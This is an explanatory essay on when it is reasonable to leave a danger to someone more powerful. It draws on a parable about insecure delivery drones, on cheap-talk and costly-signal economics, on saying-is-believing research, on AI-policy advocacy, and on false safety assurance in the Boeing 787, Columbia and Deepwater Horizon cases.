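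People are usually right when they leave things to others. The philosopher John Hardwig defends this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that if people have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, they have good reason to believe it, even if they could not follow those reasons. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper on the lifetime of certain particles, which had 99 authors because no single physicist had the time or the skills to do all the work. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself.

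Hardwig was writing about beliefs. To hand over a dangerous problem, one also has to expect the other person to do something, and an expert who knows exactly how to secure a drone may never get round to it. Handing over the problem is reasonable if:

1. there is evidence, apart from his rank and friendliness, that he can do the work;
2. he would lose more by neglecting it than he would gain;
3. he has accepted the same task that the other person is worried about;
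4. somebody will notice if he fails, while there is still time to put it right;
5. further checking would cost more than it is likely to save.

A patient who lets a surgeon remove a tumour can usually meet these conditions without knowing any surgery. The surgeon has passed examinations and done the operation many times, and his colleagues know how his patients fared. A death in the operating theatre would harm his reputation. Before he cuts, the team confirms who the patient is and what they are about to remove, and during the operation an anaesthetist watches for trouble. The patient is unconscious and couldn't usefully check anything herself.

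The second condition is the most doubtful. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation gains by recommending one, so a patient has good reason to ask a different doctor whether she needs it. Hardwig accepts that a layman who can't fault an expert's reasoning may still object that the expert stands to gain from the answer. The patient can also fail to meet the conditions herself. If she chose the surgeon because he was kind and never asked how often he had done the operation, she may get a good surgeon, but only by luck.

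Topaz meets none of the conditions. When Amber asked him about theft, he gave an answer a competent person would not have given. He fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so he gains by skipping anything slow. In Coral's account of the softened message, he agrees to something other than what worried Amber. Thieves will be the first to notice a failure. More checking would also cost little compared with the loss. Suppose a month of outside testing has a one in twenty chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost the company its entire hundred million dollars. The month is then worth five million dollars on average, far more than the testers would charge.

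By Hardwig's argument, Amber should defer to somebody, but the security expert in her story is Coral. Amber can't follow all of Coral's reasons either, and she might reasonably want a second security professional to confirm them. But she can't reasonably cite the value of expertise as a reason to trust Topaz about security.

Shepherd and Kay suggest another limit. Only an engineer can steady an unsafe building and only a doctor can treat a tumour, but the public can't leave global warming or a recession entirely to the government, because what millions of people do is part of the cause. The drones fall somewhere between these two kinds of problem. Amber can't fix them, but her money helps keep the project going, which gives her influence. She would give that up if she left the drones entirely to Topaz, as a patient leaves an operation to a surgeon.

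### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky put a much stricter view into *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online between 2010 and 2015. Harry tells his friend Hermione that what he calls heroic responsibility means whatever happens is always your fault. He says that telling Professor McGonagall doesn't make it her fault, and that you can't excuse yourself because someone else was in charge or because you did your best.

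Someone who really thought this way could not make Amber's mistake of trusting Topaz, because she would not treat his agreement as finishing the job. She would keep asking whether strangers could cheat the drones. The view is also compatible with Coral's advice to give up on what can't be saved. Amber would be responsible for the outcome she wants, safe drones for poor countries, and could pursue it by leaving Topaz and backing a better company.

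As a general rule, though, it is too demanding. If a nurse with eight patients blamed herself for every bad outcome, including those no one could have prevented, she would soon be exhausted and more likely to miss things. She would also have more to fear from bad news. In the experiments with shocks and losses, people engaged in wishful thinking when they had something to dread, so a person who expects to be at fault whatever happens may find it harder to face the evidence.

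The view can also lead people to interfere where they shouldn't. If the fact that someone is in charge is never a reason to leave a decision to them, the patient's brother may feel entitled to overrule the surgeon. The danger grows with the number of people who think like this. Suppose ten people can each take a drastic, harmful step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be a good idea. If they decide independently and none defers to the others, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky's novel includes a safeguard against it. Near the end, Harry has to swear a magical vow to take no chances with destroying the world, and if he comes to think that the vow itself would lead to disaster, he may set it aside only if a trusted friend agrees.

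A more modest version of responsibility for everything that happens keeps the useful part, which is finding out whether the person you relied on has acted and telling someone else if he hasn't. If a doctor says he will come to a patient in trouble but hasn't arrived in ten minutes, the nurse who called him calls again, and then calls his superior. She doesn't operate on the patient herself. This smaller responsibility would have been enough to keep Amber from relaxing too early.

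### Imagining the adults in the room

The wish for a stronger party can also help people think, provided they don't assume that the party exists. The LessWrong essay *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* (2025) asks readers to suppose that sane and competent adults are guiding the world through the arrival of advanced AI, and to work out what those adults would know. These are adults as children imagine them, who are sensible even about very hard questions that nobody has faced before.

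The essayist finds that picturing calm people who don't care about being heroes helps to overcome fear of AI and a psychological need to contribute personally. That need is close to the burden that heroic responsibility imposes. The imagined people would understand which kinds of people and AI systems the situation favours and how governments are likely to behave, partly because they would have talked to the people involved. They would mostly avoid actions they knew were hard to reverse. They would also have a principled view, not governed by excitement or fear, of which questions people can safely leave to AI systems and which they must answer themselves.

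Another item on the list is that the adults would know when to take a leap of faith, such as slowing down in the hope that others will follow. Such a leap fits badly with the conditions for handing a problem over, because it relies on people who have promised nothing. It may still be the right choice if going on is dangerous enough, but it is a gamble, and whoever takes it should keep watching what the others do.

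The essayist notes that what the adults would actually do is another very important question, which the essay hasn't yet considered. Readers began to answer it in the comments. One thought the adults would expect most of their plans to fail and would prepare a dozen layers of backups, partly so that other people could feel safe knowing someone had already planned for this. Another thought adults would not build something able to replace the human race until they were as sure as possible that they were doing it right. This reader added that several groups are already racing to build it, so the question is what an adult should do now.

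## What a powerful person's agreement is worth

Amber wants Topaz on her side because he, unlike her, can have the drones secured. His agreement should comfort her only as far as it shows what he will do. He may just be saying that he agrees. He may really want secure drones, as she does. Or he may be ready to make the sacrifices needed to secure them. Amber could easily confuse these, because in each case she sees a friendly, important man agreeing with her.

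In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral says she is sure Topaz is trying to build the secure drones Amber wants, and that succeeding is the hard part. Almost any founder would choose secure drones over insecure ones if both took equally long to build. But security takes longer and Topaz is in a hurry, so he could be sincere and still never spend the time. Even if Amber could tell that he meant every word, she would not know whether he would do the work.

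### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker, even when it is false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that, contrary to the common view, such statements can be informative. In its example, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

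Topaz resembles the second Sally. He would like Amber to think he will do the expensive work, whether or not he means to, because she will then stop pressing him. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT economics course, treats a speaker who always wants the same response from the listener as a standard example of someone whose talk can be completely uninformative.

When people's interests partly overlap, as most people's do, what they tell each other can be informative but vague. Suppose Topaz has privately decided how long he would delay the launch for security, and Amber thinks any delay from nothing to 20 months is equally likely. He would like her to believe the delay is two months longer than it is, but not much longer than that, because she would hold him to it. If she trusted exact figures, he would add two months, and if she subtracted two, he would add four, so she can't rely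 on an exact figure. But he can still honestly choose between "a short delay", meaning less than six months, and "a long delay", meaning more. Amber would then expect three months or 13, the averages of the two ranges. If his true figure were exactly six, he would like her to believe eight, which is five months from either estimate, so both answers would suit him equally. At any other figure, he does better by giving the true answer.

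According to the formula in Wolitzky's lecture, a more precise vocabulary would not work here. If Topaz wanted her to overestimate the delay by five months or more, even these two phrases would be useless, because he would always say "long".

Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests. They think a sensible listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe them. Topaz's agreement may therefore be worth something to Amber, but it is worth less if many leaders would agree and then do nothing.

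### Working out how much to believe

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of leaders in Topaz's position will do the expensive work. When an investor raises the subject, 95% of those who will do it sound agreeable, and so do 80% of those who won't. Out of 1,000 such leaders, 100 will act, and 95 of them sound agreeable. Of the 900 who won't act, 720 sound agreeable. In total, 815 leaders sound agreeable, and 95 of them will act. If Topaz sounds agreeable, the chance that he will act rises from 10% to about 12%.

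Suppose instead that he gives a security chief a veto over the launch. If 60% of the leaders who will act would do this, but only 5% of the others, that makes 60 leaders who will act and 45 who won't. The chance that he will act therefore rises to about 57%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, for sounding agreeable and 60/5, or 12, for the veto. Amber can multiply her starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9 after the veto.

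She learns little from Topaz's agreement because most leaders would have agreed. She would have learned more from a refusal, which would have lowered the chance to under 3%. Hearing him agree again adds little, because someone who agrees out of politeness once will probably do so again. Even if each agreement were independent evidence, he would have to agree more than fourteen times to match one refusal.

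If leaders who won't act usually refused openly, and only 20% of them sounded agreeable, agreement would raise the chance that a leader will act to about 35%. The veto would be weaker evidence if leaders granted it readily, knowing that they could dismiss a chief who used it. If 20% of those who won't act granted one, it would raise the chance only to 25%.

### Making a promise expensive to break

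Granting the veto is informative because a leader who doesn't want to do the work has a reason not to grant it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term costly signals for statements or actions whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. One kind is tying one's hands, such as a government publicly committing itself to testing AI models. Another is a sunk cost, which the sender accepts from the start. Topaz could tie his hands by promising customers in writing that no drone will go on sale until outside testers have tried and failed to rob one. He could also sink a cost by paying the testers in advance.

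Amber can also ask for more than talk. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an article in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists three ways to get better information from a biased expert: longer communication, advice from other experts, and a contract. As an investor, Amber could use a contract to make her next payment depend on a test's results.

Some of these measures can turn back into empty promises. In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's dialogue, one reader asked why Coral doesn't suggest that the company offer ten million dollars for each security hole anyone can demonstrate. Another replied that such schemes already fail because companies refuse to pay for flaws that don't seem important to the person in charge. If Topaz decides which flaws count, he may never have to pay, so somebody else would have to judge the claims.

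### What a softened request reveals

Amber wants Coral to begin with cheap measures that Topaz will accept. He is more likely to agree to these, but his agreement is weaker evidence that he will do the expensive work. Suppose she asks him only to add a page about security to the company's website. Perhaps 98% of the leaders who will do the expensive work would agree, and so would 95% of those who won't. The table compares this request with the two earlier observations, again using invented numbers and a starting chance of 10%.

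| What Topaz might do | Leaders who will act and would do this | Leaders who won't act and would do this | Chance he will act, if he does this | Chance he will act, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a page to the website | 98% | 95% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Sound agreeable about security | 95% | 80% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Grant a veto over the launch | 60% | 5% | 57.1% | 4.5% |

Topaz will almost certainly agree to the softened request, so Amber will learn almost nothing from his answer. If she asked for the veto and he refused, she would at least know to consider selling her stake or finding another way to put pressure on him.

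Amber can ask Topaz for a two-year delay politely, without dwelling on his mistakes, and his answer will still be about a two-year delay. Coral objects to softening the request, which changes what Topaz has to do.

Organisations that worry about AI have softened their requests in this way. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, describes a case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). About ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for red lines that AI must not cross. The final text referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The drafters meant the submission to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss all of it. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, argued for naming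 the risks, and then sent its own submission instead.

Segerie calls the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet about a particular audience. They may have been right that a blunter letter would have gone unread. But an official's endorsement would have revealed very little about whether he would support restrictions on AI, because he could have read into the letter whichever risks he already cared about. Segerie also warns that when officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

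### Saying is believing

Softening a message may also change what the speaker remembers. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect, which Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) review in *Shared Reality*. In the standard experiment, a participant reads about a man named Michael, who rarely changes his mind even when it might be better to, and who could be called either persistent or stubborn. The participant then describes Michael to someone who supposedly knows him and either likes or dislikes him. People tend to write "persistent" for a listener who likes Michael and "stubborn" for one who doesn't. When they later try to recall the original text, their memory is biased in the same direction as their description.

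In Higgins and Rholes's original 1978 study, people showed the bias even when they first recalled the text two weeks later. Those who expected to write a description but never did showed no bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it. If the bias affected Amber, she would describe the risk of theft to Topaz as minor and later remember Coral's warnings as milder than they were. She would then stop feeling uneasy only because she no longer remembered the danger accurately.

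The effect depends on why people adjust their message. In a 2008 experiment that Higgins and colleagues describe, some participants were paid to adjust their descriptions to suit the listener, and others exaggerated for fun. Both groups adjusted their descriptions more than participants in the standard experiment did, but their memories showed no bias. The researchers propose that people come to accept an adjusted message when they want to connect with the listener and trust him to help them understand the subject.

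Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested this idea in three experiments. Participants' memories were biased after they heard that the listener had recognised the person from their description, but not after they heard that he had failed. The bias also appeared only when the listener belonged to the participant's own group. Participants' trust in the listener's judgement of people helped explain these differences, but their mood did not. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, only people with a desirable partner adjusted their messages and showed the bias. In Pinelli (2022), speakers who addressed several audiences later remembered the person in line with an audience's view only if that audience had understood them.

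The effect also depends on the listener's status, which counts against applying it to Topaz. In another paper titled *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, about the role of status, students described an employee to either a student temp or a member of the company's board. Both groups adjusted their message to suit the listener, but only those who wrote to the temp showed a memory bias. Students trusted the temp more than the board member, although the temp knew less about the subject.

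The basic effect has appeared in many experiments. Echterhoff and colleagues listed five replications by 2005, three of which involved Higgins. In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) found that adjusting a message to a large audience also shifted speakers' own impressions. Speakers adjusted the message when they saw the audience as a real group and trusted its knowledge. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports the effect among 70 students in China, both online and face to face. That sample was small, and the reported effect on memory was very large by the usual standards of psychology, so it needs confirming.

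Most of this research measured memory for descriptions of a stranger, about whom participants had no prior opinion. Amber already has strong reasons to fear theft. She also adjusts her message largely to get something from Topaz, like the participants who did it for money. But she thinks he is bright and badly wants him as an ally. The effect might occur in her case, but these experiments don't give much reason to expect it. It seems more likely among colleagues who draft a cautious statement together, because they are equals and trust one another's judgement, though these studies didn't test that.

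### Why Coral thinks an adviser can't help

Amber's proposed Special Advisor on Robustness would be a more tangible concession than friendly words, but Coral still thinks it would achieve nothing, partly because the adviser would have no authority. She compares securing a new kind of system this way to building a house when you may touch the bricks only with tweezers. For a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. If the adviser lacks that authority, she expects the person in charge to treat the adviser's demands as an opening offer and "bargain down reality". Topaz might agree to half of the demands, but a thief could still get in through any one of the remaining holes.

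Coral also doubts that Topaz or the investors could choose a good adviser. She borrows an idea from Paul Graham, an investor and essayist, about why large companies rarely hire brilliant designers. People with good taste can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it. If Samsung tried to hire its own Steve Jobs, it would get someone good at impersonating him to an executive who couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, people who lack security mindset will tend to hire someone who talks impressively about risk. This is one reason Coral thinks a rival drone company with more money wouldn't help either, since the investors would probably put another Topaz in charge.

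A veto would give the adviser authority, but it wouldn't help if the adviser couldn't recognise an insecure drone. Amber would have to ask how Topaz chose the adviser as well as what the adviser may do. The same two questions apply to board seats and safety teams at AI companies.

A LessWrong reader who commented on MIRI's dialogue described how a medical equipment company got around the problem of choosing security experts. When it decided to take security more seriously, it gave the job to a developer who had become a manager there. He hired consultants, took courses and went to hackers' conferences, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire real security professionals. The reader thought the best way for a company to learn was to immerse a smart, loyal employee in the world of people who have the skill, and to accept that some of the money would be spent on failures.

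The reader said the same thing happened at a second large company, but the security staff there eventually tired of having no influence and left. These are one person's recollections of two firms. They suggest that an insider can solve the problem of choosing an adviser but still needs authority to make any difference.

### Coral's odds

When Coral tells Amber that the project is hopeless, Amber argues that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz's project at 1,000,000 to 1. If she and Amber were very polite and managed to give him a few tips, they might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success.

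The same improvement would matter far more to a project that started with a 15% chance. Multiplying its odds of 15 to 85 by five gives 75 to 85, or a chance of about 47%. If a secure fleet were worth $100 million, the improvement would be worth about $32 million to this project and about $400 to Topaz's. To get Topaz to 10%, Amber would have to multiply his odds by more than 100,000.

Coral therefore recommends spending effort on projects in the middle of the range. She assumes, without offering evidence, that the same effort multiplies the odds about equally wherever a project starts. A team that already takes security seriously might get much more out of a few tips than Topaz would, which would strengthen her advice. But a very bad project might have a simple mistake that one conversation could fix.

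Someone who shared Coral's starting point and then saw Topaz grant the veto would have to conclude that his chance was about 12 in a million. With odds that extreme, almost nothing Topaz did could change her mind.

### Are the odds too extreme?

A LessWrong reader doubted that anyone could justify Coral's odds of a million to one against Topaz succeeding, and asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The reader said that people who can be trusted to write secure software allow for their whole picture of a situation being wrong. The objection is strong, because Coral has never met Topaz and admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. If she allows a 1% chance that she has misjudged him, and gives him a 10% chance of success in that case, his overall chance is at least one in a thousand, which is a thousand times her estimate.

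Her practical conclusion still holds after this correction. Multiplying odds of one in a thousand by five gives a chance of about 0.5%, which is still a poor return if Amber could spend the effort elsewhere. But if the starting chance were 10%, the same improvement would raise it to about 36%, and the conclusion would no longer hold. Amber's decision depends on whether Topaz is nearly hopeless or merely unpromising, and Coral infers that he is nearly hopeless from a few remarks Amber passed on.

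### Learning security after the launch

The same reader pointed to PayPal, which did not expect fraud when it started and succeeded largely because it learned to fight it. In 2005, Graham advised new companies to ignore heavy-duty security at first, because they need to be free to experiment with their design. Another reader, who had worked for a fraud-prevention firm, said banks often treat fraud as a small yearly cost and reasonably decline the more elaborate precautions security experts want.

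Coral accepts part of this, saying that fixing flaws as they appear isn't wrong for a product that can't hurt anyone or lose anything valuable. She asks whether the drones carry only a little of the company's money at a time, whether the company could repay every customer for a day's losses, and whether it checks paper receipts against its records daily. With those safeguards, the company could survive its first thefts and learn from them, but Amber says it has none of the three.

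PayPal shows that a company can begin without a plan for fraud and succeed, which makes Coral's certainty look worse. But it is only one company, and people write books about the companies that survived. Its example also supports a smaller request that would actually reduce the danger: Amber could ask Topaz to limit how much money each drone carries. The drones would still not be secure, but thieves could take less.

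### Politeness and access

The reader also complained that Coral's contempt puts people off, and argued that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who avoids confrontation, has done much more than Yudkowsky to get people to take concern about advanced AI seriously. The reader knew of no social science on whether abrasive advocates help their cause, so this is an impression, though a plausible one. It doesn't conflict with the argument about softening, because Bostrom's manner is separate from the content of his warnings. But Amber needs more than wider public concern, since someone still has to pay for the work.

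Access to a powerful person can also be worth having even if he does nothing at first, because people seldom change their minds after one conversation. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Amber might therefore be right to protect her relationship with Topaz. But she would need to notice if a year of friendly meetings hadn't changed the drones, and at some point to use the relationship to ask for something he didn't want to give.

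### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie defends access on a much larger scale. He argues that the main obstacle to making AI safer is now that companies and governments don't apply the good practices they already know, rather than a lack of ideas. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. He cites a 2025 estimate that researchers in American AI governance outnumber advocates by about 3.6 to 1. He thinks the ratio should be closer to one to one, or perhaps three advocates to each researcher. He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

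To show what political will could achieve, he cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies continue roughly as they are, and at about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%. If these guesses are anywhere near right, Coral's arithmetic supports advocacy here, because a 55% chance of avoiding takeover is in the middle of the range, where multiplying the odds makes a large difference. But the lower figures apply only if governments act, and advocates may have little chance of getting them to.

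Segerie wants people to judge advocacy by how many minds it changes, and he separates levels of change, since a simple count could reward empty talk. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people see a big problem. At level 1 she is convinced of it, at level 2 she actively pushes for safety, and at level 3 she does so even at some sacrifice or without allies. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, which he places at level 0 or 1. He counted about three members at level 3. One was Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced a bill to require safety evaluations of advanced AI before release while his own party's administration was pushing the other way.

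An advocate would report 40 successes by counting public statements, but only three by counting politicians willing to make sacrifices over the problem. The statements still have some value, since people usually have to hear of a problem before they will make sacrifices over it. One of Segerie's readers proposed a finer scale, which Segerie welcomed, with separate steps for agreeing in private, agreeing in public, doing something once and repeatedly spending political capital. Commitment may still be needed after a law passes. Segerie fears that the European Union's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties unless officials care enough to enforce it. He says this has largely happened with the Union's law on social media.

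## Safety work that reassures without informing

If Topaz hired testers and sent Amber a thick report showing that the drones had passed every test, she would have better evidence than his word. How much better would depend on whether insecure drones would have failed those tests. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, looked at the tests, reviews and risk assessments that organisations had carried out before four well-known accidents. Many of these had made people more confident without showing them the danger.

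### Three things safety work can do

The safety researchers Rae and Alexander divide safety work into three kinds by its purpose. Ensurance makes a system safer, as when an engineer adds a second, different way of stopping a machine. Assessment helps people find out how safe the system is, for example by estimating how often a part will fail. Assurance demonstrates safety to people who did neither kind of work, such as customers, regulators and senior managers.

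A single task can serve all three purposes. An engineer who tries to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements is doing assurance, but he may also find a bug and fix it. Assessment and assurance are especially easy to confuse because the same test can serve for both. Regulators typically assume that a test good enough to demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. When it wouldn't have, Rae and Alexander call the problem "probative blindness" ("probative" means tending to prove something), by which they mean that a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems.

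The definition has three parts: somebody carried out a particular activity at a particular time, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result. The beliefs that matter are those of the people who decide about the design or its use, who often have not run the tests themselves. The definition excludes tests that nobody ran, poster campaigns that were never meant to inform anyone, and warnings that managers understood but failed to act on.

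Because the definition refers to unchanged beliefs, it can apply when nothing has gone wrong. If competent inspectors find no cracks in a sound bridge, its owners will go on believing that it is safe, and all three parts of the definition will be met. Rae and Alexander avoided defining the problem by false beliefs because people can usually tell only in hindsight which beliefs were false. But their wording also fits badly with one of their own cases, in which officials' beliefs changed for the worse: they knew about a danger, held a risk assessment and then lost sight of the danger.

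A better criterion is whether the activity would have revealed any danger that existed, which is again a matter of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a drone is as likely to be secure as not. If testers pass 99% of secure drones and 20% of insecure ones, a pass raises the probability that the drone is secure from 50% to 83%. If they pass 95% of insecure ones, a pass raises it only to 51%. Both reports might look equally thorough to Amber. To tell them apart, she would need to know how often the testers pass insecure drones.

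### The Boeing 787's batteries

Investigators answered that question about a battery test after two failures on Boeing's 787. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in an empty one parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failed during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. In each battery, one cell overheated, probably because of a short circuit inside it, and the heat spread to other cells.

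The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. Rae and Alexander give Boeing's estimate as once in 10 billion hours, but both the American and the Japanese investigators give 10 million. When the two batteries failed, the 787s in service had flown a total of less than 52,000 hours. At one venting per 10 million hours, the chance of two such failures in 52,000 hours was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate.

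Boeing's confidence rested largely on work by GS Yuasa, which made the batteries. About 14,000 similar GS Yuasa cells were in industrial use, and none had failed. In November 2006, the company had also driven a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. GS Yuasa, Boeing and Thales, which had designed that part of the electrical system, concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire.

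GS Yuasa did its nail test on a prototype that differed from the final design. The prototype was no hotter than it would be on a typical flight, although the finished battery was allowed to reach 70°C. It also lacked the ground wire that connects the battery's case to the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) reports that when investigators drove nails into finished batteries, the heat spread in both tests with a ground wire but not in the one without it. American investigators got the heat to spread without the wire, but at 70°C. GS Yuasa had therefore tested its battery under conditions in which even a dangerous one was likely to pass. Four later tests are not many, but they are much more informative about the nail test than another review of the paperwork would have been.

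GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for wrinkled cell windings and stray debris, either of which could cause a short circuit, and rejected fewer than 1% of the batteries. The NTSB found that the scans could not reliably show these defects, so the low rejection rate was no evidence that the cells were free of them.

Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its analysis, Boeing used Thales's, and engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the result, so four organisations seemed to agree. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, only one flaw in eight will get past them all. But reviewers who accept the same figure on trust will all miss any error in it, however many reviewers there are.

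The FAA had been worried enough about these batteries to set nine special conditions for their use. Rae and Alexander think it then let fairly weak evidence settle its concerns. Boeing itself required the chance of smoke to be below one in 10 million, and the estimate came out at about that figure. People have little reason to question an estimate that meets the requirement, though the match doesn't show that anyone worked backwards from the answer.

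### How much a clean record can prove

Boeing needed a very low failure rate, and tests can establish one only if there are a great many of them. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so n trials without one show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. For example, a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

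To support a rate of one in 10 million hours in this way, Boeing would have needed 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take seven and a half years to fly that many. A rate of one in ten billion would need 30 billion hours, or 7,500 years of flying by the same airliners. Engineers therefore have to get such figures partly from analysis, and the accuracy of the figures depends on the assumptions in that analysis.

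A failure estimate based on GS Yuasa's industrial cells can be reasonable for industry and badly wrong for an aeroplane. If the 14,000 cells had averaged two years of continuous service (an invented figure), they would have run for about 245 million hours. For a battery of eight cells, as on the 787, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about one in 10 million hours, the same as Boeing's estimate. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts that work under similar conditions. But it found no documented comparison between the strain on cells in industry and in an aeroplane, where they must also withstand changes in altitude.

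The bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because a thief looks for the rare inputs that random trials miss.

### Columbia's foam

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge near one of the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. Columbia broke up on its way home sixteen days later, and all seven astronauts died.

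NASA's original requirements did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Debris still damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and engineers said afterwards that they would have found it hard to approve the launch if they had known this would happen. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

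Foam broke off the same ramp in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's. When managers met later that month to approve the next launch, NASA's headquarters safety office presented an estimated 99% chance that no foam would come off that area, although nobody had fixed the cause. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) called the calculation a sleight of hand. The calculation covered only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which left out three earlier losses. It also treated flights without pictures as flights without a loss, and combined the left ramp with the right one, which had never been seen to shed foam. The 99% figure presumably came from counting one loss in 122 ramps, which gives 99.2%.

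The board counted seven foam losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. That count includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that NASA had overlooked in its own pictures. Without those three, the safety office could still have found four losses in 71 flights, or nearly 6%. Hindsight therefore explains less than half of the gap between 1% and 10%.

Managers also argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a disaster on up to one flight in 37. All four flights known to have lost foam from the ramp had landed safely, but for so few trials the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 53% on the risk. Those four landings therefore could not rule out an even chance of disaster the next time the ramp lost foam.

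During Columbia's flight, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from a strike to the wing. Crater predicted dangerous damage, but it was being used far outside the range of impacts it had been checked against, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. The team believed the model exaggerated damage and judged the wing would hold. Because they were not sure, they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but nobody passed on the request. Rae and Alexander say the team's doubts faded from the analysis as it went up to the managers, who took it as confirmation that the strike was harmless.

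When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, but managers also declined to request pictures taken from outside the shuttle. They had told one another that the strike posed no danger before the analysis began.

### The pressure tests on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon ran a test that showed danger. They were preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which they had just sealed at the bottom with cement. To check the seal, they lowered the pressure in the well, closed the pipe and watched for the pressure to rise again, which would probably mean oil or gas was leaking in.

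The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reconstructed the readings, in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Where the crew measured | Lowest pressure they reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Drill pipe, first attempt | 266 | Rose to 1,262 |
| Drill pipe, second attempt | 0 | Rose to at least 773 |
| Drill pipe, third attempt | 0 | Rose to 1,400 |
| Kill line, a narrower pipe | 0 | No flow for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 |

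According to BP's supervisors on the rig, a member of the crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the well squeezed the drill pipe from outside. The kill line led to the same place as the drill pipe, so it should have shown the same pressure. No one seems to have explained why it didn't. They decided at eight that evening that the well had passed the test. The well blew out that night, and eleven men died.

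Whether this test would have revealed danger depended partly on the people who read the gauges. The equipment responded correctly to a leak, but the crew did not accept its readings. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that the crew went ahead although several tests had failed to demonstrate that the cement was sound.

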